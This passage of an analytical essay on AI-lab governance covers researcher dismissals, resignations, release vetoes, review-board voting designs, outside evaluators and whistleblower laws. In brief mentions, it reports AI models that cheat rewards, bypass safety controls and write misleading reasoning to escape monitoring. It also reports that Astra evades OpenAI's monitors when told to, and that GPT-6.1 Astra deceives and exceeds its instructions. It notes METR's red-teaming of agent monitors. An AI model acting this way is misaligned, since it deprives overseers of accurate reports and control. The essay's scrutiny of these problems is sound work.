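- Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't.
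- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests as a corporation. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

In the letter they also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor, as the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company.

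### What would settle it

Both sides say the company's complaint was about how the three handled information. They disagree about whether the complaint was justified and whether it was the real reason.

Korbak's account is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's, because he says the company privately gave his contact with METR as the reason, while its public statements don't mention METR. But OpenAI could have accepted the contact and still believed that he shared something he shouldn't have. It had invited METR in, which suggests it was open to some outside scrutiny, though it might still have disliked the contents of the detailed report on the break-in that METR published in August.

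The messages between Korbak and METR would help most, but they probably contain confidential details about OpenAI's models, so neither side can easily publish them. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but hadn't criticized the company. Wang's dismissal would look like a pretext if an engineer who kept old access to someone's email had only been reminded to give it up, and like ordinary enforcement if OpenAI had fired that engineer too.

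The three wrote that their abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that current employees were afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside evaluators less access. The three have a stake in the dispute and no longer work alongside the employees they describe.

Still, dismissals can make people more cautious even if they were fair. Employees who don't know which message got Korbak fired can't tell which messages are safe to send. A careful person will then tell METR less than the rules allow, and nobody will notice what was left out. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping the details private, but it could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may share with an evaluator and who can approve an exception.

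### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

Other critics left by choice. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI after losing faith that it would make responsible decisions on its own. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Their reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril".

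Jacob Coxon drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said they were racing to build AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

More than 100 million people saw Jacob Coxon's posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within a month, the speaker of New York's city council had invited him to testify at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

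*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't say it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), so it's unlikely that he did it for money.

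Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reported that other current employees also agreed publicly. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but the plan he then published was to carry on building.

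The Anthropic and OpenAI cases aren't comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic tolerates dissent and OpenAI doesn't. Coxon and Hubinger gave their opinions of the whole industry, while OpenAI accused its three researchers of mishandling particular information. OpenAI's staff were also voicing general doubts without apparent trouble. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) noted that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast.

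Employees also need less courage to say that AI is dangerous when their chief executive says so too. Amodei had long warned about the risks, so an employee who agreed with Coxon was mostly agreeing with Amodei. It would be harder for an employee to oppose the release of a particular model shortly before its launch, and none of these public statements was an objection of that kind.

Coxon's complaint is mainly about competition, not internal politics. Everyone he described had the same worry and gave the same reason for carrying on. But his departure could affect later decisions at Anthropic, because a company that loses its most worried employees will hear fewer objections.

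### Doubts about models nobody has released

In November 2026, employees at both companies raised doubts much closer to a release decision. In another article headed *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates.

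The sources said that models trained with rewards get better at cheating to earn them, sometimes by bypassing safety controls. They also said that the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it, so the people monitoring them learn less.

Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models for internal use. Several said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

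OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us". It said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources is a lot for one article, but both companies employ thousands of people, and some of Mills's sources were outside the companies. "Many" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. Employees satisfied with the safety work have little reason to contact a journalist, and others may stay silent for fear of losing their jobs. An anonymous survey of everyone who works on a model, taken before its release review, would be much better evidence.

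The fear about profits is a prediction. At the time of the article, the companies hadn't released these models, which suggests that somebody's doubts were having an effect. Keeping a model internal could also be politically convenient, since it avoids a public accident and lets staff keep using the model for their own research.

### When researchers are hard to replace

Some employees have persuaded executives to change their decisions. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported in October that a small group of leading researchers had unusual influence over executives. The best of them are so scarce that companies have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

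Her best example is OpenAI's attitude to regulation. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company in that direction. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a political group that supports the AI industry. He had given it money before, and some researchers had publicly criticized the group.

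Employees have also organized across companies. A petition about "pacing the frontier", meaning being able to slow the development of the most advanced AI, drew 1,224 signatures from staff at leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

OpenAI agreed that it has a lot of internal debate but said that the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drove its policy positions. Curi's sources said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Both explanations are plausible, and people who campaigned for a change are likely to overestimate their part in it. Brockman's cancelled donation is the most persuasive case of their influence because the researchers had criticized that particular group, though he may have had other reasons to cancel.

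### Is this a safeguard?

If the researchers were right about regulation, their pressure improved OpenAI's decisions. Most of them don't seem to have been seeking power or credit, so this wasn't internal politics in the sense used here. But they still relied on leverage, since executives had to listen because the researchers could leave, whether or not their arguments were good.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, the staff's threat to leave helped to bring him back. Whether people see this as employees saving the company or removing a check on its chief executive depends on whether they think the firing was a mistake. The staff also had a financial interest in the outcome.

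Pressure from researchers can also make a company hard to deal with. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official, however, called the company an incredible partner.

None of these examples is a release decision. Supporting a bill in Illinois is a smaller concession for a company than delaying its flagship model for three months, and executives may agree to the first to avoid the second. Researchers may have considerable influence over launches, but nobody has documented a case in which a threat to resign stopped one.

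This kind of influence depends on a shortage of talent. The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had sensible concerns too, but their employers didn't fear losing them. The shortage may end. The employees who signed the petition wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, researchers could lose their bargaining power just as the models they worry about become more capable.

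The employees with the most leverage are probably still those who make models more powerful, and they also gain the most from a launch. Testers, policy staff and programme managers are easier to replace. Scarce skills don't protect everyone who has them. Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs even though they were researchers at a leading developer.

People lower in the hierarchy have almost no say. Chappidi and Singh cite research on the workers who produce, clean and label training data. These workers are often more likely than the designers to be harmed by AI systems, but have less prominence and power. A contractor who labels violent images all day may be the first to notice that a filter doesn't work. She is unlikely to have any influence with a vice-president, and if she threatens to quit, the company can quickly replace her.

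## Decision rules inside the company: review boards, vetoes and recorded dissent

Employees can argue against a release or threaten to quit, but neither gives them the right to stop it. A company can give someone that right, and it can set rules for how reviewers vote and what they record. Each rule blocks one kind of political behavior, but people then usually look for ways around the rule.

### Who can stop a release

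OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on that decision. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them, so a member who opposes a launch may need the same executive's approval a few months later to keep the seat. The framework has no rules about members' pay or promotion.

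The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the resulting commitments, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it (Delaware News, 2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and has the exclusive right to appoint and remove its directors (Mondaq). On safety questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticized the restructuring, considers this restriction on directors the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained.

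The separation is incomplete, though. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Bret Taylor chairs both its board and the company's, and the Foundation owns a significant stake in the company. A profitable launch therefore also makes the charity richer. In September 2026 the Foundation gave a seat on the committee to Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has often warned about the dangers of AI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

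Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in an interview that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he wouldn't say whether it had (Fortune, 2025). A veto can work without being used if executives hold back models they expect the committee to reject, but outsiders can't distinguish this from a committee that never objects.

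Anthropic gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer. According to an October 2026 Fortune article on Anthropic's filing to go public, a single share that the founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects that majority of the board.

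The trustees therefore have no direct vote on a release. If they thought one was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors to intervene or elect new directors, and the model could easily launch before they succeeded. Kaplan isn't a check on the founders, though he may well be the right person to judge a model's dangers.

Google has published less about who decides. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a "safety case", a written argument that the risks are acceptable, for any model that had reached one of its danger thresholds. An "appropriate corporate governance body" had to approve the safety case before general release. The framework mentioned several internal councils but didn't explain who chose their members or who could overrule them. Google has since revised the document.

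### OpenAI pauses

OpenAI's rules were tested on the night of 6 August 2026, when the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

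OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. Among the new safeguards, monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

The rule worked partly because doubt alone was enough to trigger the restrictions on Astra, whereas engineers on the Challenger call and in the Starliner meetings felt that they had to prove the danger. OpenAI now applies the same principle to alarms from its monitoring system. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without having to persuade a manager who wants the run to continue.

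This is OpenAI's own account, however, and the pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, when looking cautious also helped the company's reputation. The rules were unfinished too, since OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the added protections, including an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. It also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The release was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards for Critical models but doesn't ban their release. But four weeks is a short time to build safeguards against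 a new kind of danger and show that they work.

OpenAI's next decision was more costly. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

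Someone at OpenAI was therefore able to stop a flagship launch on safety grounds. Neither Beaumont nor Jackson reported who it was or what the advisory group had recommended, so the formal rules may have played little part in the decision. Executives also had a selfish reason to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, had argued in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave unless there was a pause.

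### Thresholds set in advance

If a company decides in advance which results will stop a launch, an executive can't hold a rival's model to a stricter standard than a friend's. Lobbying on the day of the decision also becomes less useful, as Milgrom's theory predicts. OpenAI had defined "Critical" in writing well before Astra existed, which made the finding harder to dismiss.

People can still disagree about what a written rule means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. Fortune (2026) reported that the argument was partly over unclear wording, and that the Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release. Vague wording gives power to whoever interprets it, and at OpenAI the advisory group decides in doubtful cases whether the framework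 covers a model. That is better than in 2023, when two executives gave Murati different accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

The people who want a launch can also change the rule that would delay it. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to hold back models that reached its danger thresholds until the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so regardless of what competitors did. According to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), Kaplan explained to Time magazine that the company faced competitive pressure and needed flexibility to remain viable.

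Competition is a serious reason, and Anthropic added regular risk reports in the same revision. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company later paused some advanced training anyway, amid concerns about rogue agents. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone changed the policy to advance a career. But under the previous version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to obey the threshold, could also propose changes to the policy, including removing the threshold. The board approved changes after consulting the trustees.

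Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but the exception still gives anyone who wants to launch a model a reason to look for a reckless competitor.

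As a remedy, a company could apply stricter thresholds at once but apply weaker ones only to models that it hasn't started training. This would make it harder for an executive to propose a change to suit a particular launch. OpenAI currently presents material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to the board's safety committee and publishes the reasons within 30 days of the update, by which time the model that prompted the change could already be on sale.

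### A veto for someone who doesn't need the launch

A head of safety whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive has a reason to approve the chief executive's favourite model. The company could let the board set the head of safety's pay, and give the head of safety a veto that only the board can overrule.

The best evidence on this comes from banks, which employ chief risk officers to restrain colleagues who earn bonuses from lending and trading. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), rated risk management at about 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was a top executive whose pay was close to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses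 and better share performance during it.

Cautious banks may be more likely to hire strong risk officers, so the officers may deserve less of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. Their index also measures status more than independence, since a highly paid risk officer may own a lot of the bank's shares. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) came closer to testing independence. They found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

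After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with its own funding from headquarters, no responsibility for cost or schedule, and the sole right to grant exceptions to technical standards. NASA created a version of this, and the authority's officials helped keep the crew off Starliner's return flight. But despite their independence, they faced hostile meetings and didn't control the agenda. The Columbia investigators had also recommended that the authority decide what counted as an anomalous event, which might have prevented the long delay in classifying the Starliner flight as a mishap.

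Giving someone an independent veto can make a company too cautious, because that person will share the blame for an accident but lose nothing from a delay. Executives may respond by keeping decisions away from the veto holder. They could call a launch an experiment, as a Google director did when explaining why reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on releasing Bard. Or they could deliver the test results the night before the launch, so that a careful review would look like obstruction.

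### One name on the decision

When a committee of eight approves a launch, each member can expect a small share of the blame and may leave the careful reading to others. A company can avoid this by naming one person who will answer for the decision. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when such an arrangement stops people from free riding on a reputation they share with colleagues.

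The company could name a scapegoat. A chief executive who hands the decision to a delegate, as OpenAI's framework allows, could escape much of the blame, as players who delegated did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. So the record should also name whoever chose the delegate and note any instructions they gave.

Anthropic's arrangement puts two names on each decision. This makes it harder to blame a subordinate, but each person could later say they relied on the other. Recording which questions each of them personally checked would help.

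A person whose name will be on a decision may also collect other people's signatures for protection. A head of safety might ask the lawyers, the security team and two outside consultants to approve every report. This may improve the tests a little, but it soon spreads responsibility across a group again, as a committee does.

### Write first, talk later

Reviewers who commit to an opinion before hearing the boss's can't copy the boss. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts, then let some see other people's answers. Those students' answers became more alike but no more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident in them.

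In a release review, each person could write down their estimate of the chance of a serious accident, the main reason for it and the test result that would change their mind. OpenAI already does something like this as a company, documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

This works only if the chief executive cooperates. Prendergast's tester, who had heard his boss say "about 2%", would write 2% on the form as readily as he would say it in the meeting. Reviewers could also agree on their answers over lunch, much as the Federal Reserve's governors held their real discussion the day before the official one.

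People may also defend a written estimate out of pride after better evidence arrives, so the company could collect a second estimate after the discussion and treat changes as normal. Comparing the two would also help detect politics. Reviewers who lower their estimates after a tester explains a new result are probably responding to evidence, but political pressure is the more likely explanation if they do so after the chief executive talks about the launch.

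### Putting dissent on file

A dissent channel is a formal way for an employee to object to a decision and have the objection heard and recorded. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company applies it, but the framework does not require the advisory group to record who disagreed or to pass a minority's reasons to the chief executive.

The most important step is getting objections to the person who makes the final decision. Thiokol's first recommendation never reached the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch, and a director removed the reviewers' recommendation from Google's risk evaluation of Bard. A company could require that any objection go to the final decision-maker in the objector's own words and that the decision-maker answer it in writing, which would make it much harder for an executive to claim later that nobody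 had warned them.

Some organizations try to guarantee an objection by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they think of it. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups with any of three versions of a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may still be better than having no dissenter. Charles Schwenk (1990) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

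A devil's advocate in a launch review also gives everyone an excuse, because the minutes will record a vigorous objection even if the person who made it was happy to launch and the person with real doubts stayed silent.

Recording dissent gives reviewers a reason to object just to protect themselves from blame. A reviewer who files a mild objection to every launch will always have one to point to after an accident, but colleagues will soon stop reading them. The company can discourage this by requiring each objector to name the extra test or safeguard that would satisfy them. A reviewer who only wants protection will find this awkward, since the company might run the test and resolve the objection.

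### Five reviewers and a ballot box

In Delgado-Vega and Shaver's model, a rival has no career reason to support a project if the board can't see who helped. Secret votes could therefore discourage strategic endorsement, but nobody can hold reviewers responsible for votes that stay secret for ever. A company could try to combine secrecy with accountability by sealing the ballots and opening them only after a serious incident.

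Suppose five reviewers vote on a new coding agent, and a majority decides. They all agree that the company should launch it only if the chance of a serious accident is below 5%. Their private estimates are 2%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 20%, so an honest vote would reject the agent three to two. The chief executive loves the agent and will remember who supported it.

Each reviewer has three personal concerns, which we can measure in points:

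- The chief executive's gratitude for a yes vote is worth 3 points.
- Voting against one's own judgment costs 1 point.
- Having voted for a release that causes an accident costs 20 points, if people find out.

In a public vote, the reviewer who estimates the risk at 8% gains 3 points for voting yes. She loses 1.6 points in expected blame (8% of 20) and 1 point for voting against her judgment. She still ends up 0.4 points better off than if she voted no, so she votes yes, and the agent passes by three votes to two. The same arithmetic gives the other results.

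| Reviewer's estimate | Public vote | Secret vote | Sealed vote | Sealed vote if blame costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 12% | No | No | No | No |
| 20% | No | No | No | No |
| Outcome | Released | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The sealed vote differs from the secret one in how hard people work, although so far it has seemed no better. Suppose the reviewer who puts the risk at 4% hasn't read the full test results. Reading them would take a weekend, which she values at half a point. She thinks the results are equally likely to show a risk of 1% or 7%.

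If the vote stays secret permanently, she gains nothing by reading the results. With sealed ballots, voting yes without reading them exposes her to 0.8 points of expected blame. If she reads them, she can vote yes at 1% and no at 7%, which cuts her expected blame to 0.1 points. That reduction of 0.7 points outweighs the half point of work, so she spends her weekend reading.

In the public vote, she is better off not reading the results. She would vote yes even at 7% to earn the chief executive's gratitude, so reading them could only make her uncomfortable about her vote.

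The last column of the table shows the main weakness of sealed ballots. If blame subtracts 40 points instead of 20, the reviewer who puts the risk at 4% votes no, although she thinks the agent is safe enough. Five reviewers with that estimate would reject it unanimously. Nobody would hold them responsible, because an agent that the company doesn't release can't cause the accident that opens the ballots. The company could reduce this bias by also opening a random sample of ballots after two years, including some from rejected launches. But then some reviewers might vote to please a chief executive they expect to still be there.

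Heavier blame would have fixed the public vote. At 40 points, the reviewer at 8% fears blame more than they wish to please, so they vote no and the agent fails to win approval. But a company can't set blame that precisely or control how grateful the chief executive feels.

There is little direct evidence on sealed votes. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee dissented less once they knew transcripts of their meetings would be published after five years, so a delay may not make people candid. However, the Fed releases its transcripts whether or not anything went wrong, and its members voted in front of each other. Cockpit voice recorders are a closer comparison in one respect, since investigators normally listen to them only after an accident or serious incident, but pilots aren't voting on a colleague's project.

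A unanimous count would reveal how everyone voted, so the company should announce only whether the agent passed. A reviewer could still tell the chief executive that she voted yes, but the claim would carry little weight because nobody could check it. The executives who wanted the launch shouldn't decide what counts as an incident, because they may conclude that the rules are ambiguous, as NASA's officials did with Starliner. At a company like OpenAI, where the reviewers only advise, the chief executive could still release an agent they had rejected, but the result would at least be on file.

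### Internal audit

Someone has to keep the sealed ballots and check that people follow the other rules. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should have a team for this, as banks do. Internal auditors examine how well the company manages its risks and report to the board instead of senior management, but they don't decide whether to release a model.

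Auditors would give the safety committee of OpenAI's board a source of information other than the company's leaders. They could tell the committee whether the testers had used the current version of the model and whether anyone had removed a recommendation from an earlier draft. Schuett suggests that auditors could also be a point of contact for whistleblowers.

He acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice. Auditors who understand frontier models could probably earn more by building them. Staff will also learn what the auditors look for. An auditor can easily confirm that five reviewers filed their estimates before a meeting, but it is much harder to find out whether they had already agreed on the numbers.

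## Outside checks: evaluators, whistleblower law and regulators

Internal auditors may hope for a better job in the company, which limits their independence. Outside evaluators don't compete for jobs there or need the chief executive's approval for promotion. They can also make bad findings harder to hide. When a director at Google removed the reviewers' recommendation from the risk evaluation of Bard, the public learned of it only because people talked to a newspaper. If an outside evaluator had planned to publish the same recommendation, Google's leaders would have had to prepare a response.

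But internal politics can also affect outside reviews. The company usually chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and sets the deadline. A product head who fears a hard review can hand over the model four days before the launch, or propose an evaluator with a record of lenient reviews. A clean report will then protect her from blame much as a colleague's signature would, because after an accident she can say that independent experts found nothing, and few people will ask how long they had to look. So the executives keenest on an outside review may be the ones with private doubts about the model.

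### Who lets the evaluators in, and who pays

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, relies mainly on donations. It doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and computing credits from them. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how the company had trained the model. Because this information was sensitive, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said that none of its other published reports had been subject to it. METR learned more than it would have from outside, but readers can't tell how the approval requirement affected the report.

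The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR planned to spend two days on the premises, and OpenAI invited it back twice because the first data was too limited. OpenAI also provided the roughly $400,000 of credits used in the work for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The company under investigation therefore supplied the evidence, the time on site and one of the main tools. METR's report was unflattering, so this help doesn't seem to have softened its findings, but OpenAI could have refused the second visit.

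METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, from the same month, describes wider coverage.

Governments have evaluators too, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Taxpayers fund them, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a nonprofit lacks. Their early access to models has depended on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024, which covered major models before and after release. The institutes have published some results and shared others privately with the developers. A company might give less access to an institute that has embarrassed it, and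 ministers who want the company to build a data centre may prefer to raise problems privately.

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

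AI evaluators could work under similar rules, with developers paying into a fund and somebody else choosing who tests which model. Rechecking their work would be harder than measuring a chimney a second time, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Four sets of rules

Companies can decline a voluntary evaluation, so lawmakers have begun to require some openness. Laws in California, New York and Illinois follow nearly the same template for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take an enormous amount of computing power to train. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of that law's text; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act; and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The last column covers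 the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
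| Outside assessment | Company must disclose how far it used one | Company must disclose how far it used one | Annual audit | Expected, with exceptions |
| Special protection for employees who object | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |

### What changes for a manager

California's law requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a manager who skips a promised test can get the company fined up to $1 million. The maximum fine is less than OpenAI was offering to pay its head of preparedness for two years' work. Lawmakers had earlier set the maximum at $10 million, according to a legislative analysis. Executives would probably worry more about a lawsuit that put internal emails in front of a judge than about the fine.

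A company can also lower its risk by promising less. If it materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see if it weakens a promise. But it doesn't have to justify a promise that was vague from the start.

The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the speaker acted reasonably and in good faith. This exception could encourage managers to keep bad news from whoever speaks for the company, because an executive who never heard about a bad test result can defend a false statement more easily than one who did. A chief executive who has received a written objection can't claim not to have known about it.

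Large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This gives someone outside the company a view of decisions that don't involve a public release. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier draft of the law would have made the assessments public. Developers must send summaries every three months by default, but may choose another reasonable schedule. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the schedule.

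New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would make it harder to avoid blame by leaving a failure unclassified, as NASA's officials may have done with Starliner. The 72 hours can start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has called it one. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds involve death or injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not in tests designed to provoke this. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in would count.

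New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. This is a normal legal defence, since a criminal who misuses a model deserves much of the blame. But it gives a company's lawyers a reason to collect evidence against suppliers and customers before any harm occurs.

### What changes for an employee who objects

A California tester who thinks a release is dangerous can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Few of the disputes in earlier sections would reach that level. But the law also protects reports that the company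 has broken its own framework, however small the danger, so a tester is more likely to be protected when reporting a skipped test than when predicting a disaster.

The list of people whistleblowers may tell leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. It would be of little help to someone in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers, where contact with METR, one such evaluator, was at issue.

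The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from it, so it doesn't cover contract workers who label violent images. A product engineer who notices a flaw outside their job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Such engineers already risk being ignored, and the lack of special protection gives them another reason to keep quiet.

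The law makes motive easier to prove for the people it does cover. An employee who loses their job has to show that their report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. It would naturally do this by showing how it treated other people who broke the same rule. A manager who wants to get rid of an objector therefore needs a consistent record, and may start compiling one early.

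Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This would have been useful to Sutskever, who feared that his memo about Altman would leak. Luskin (2025) criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees their rights.

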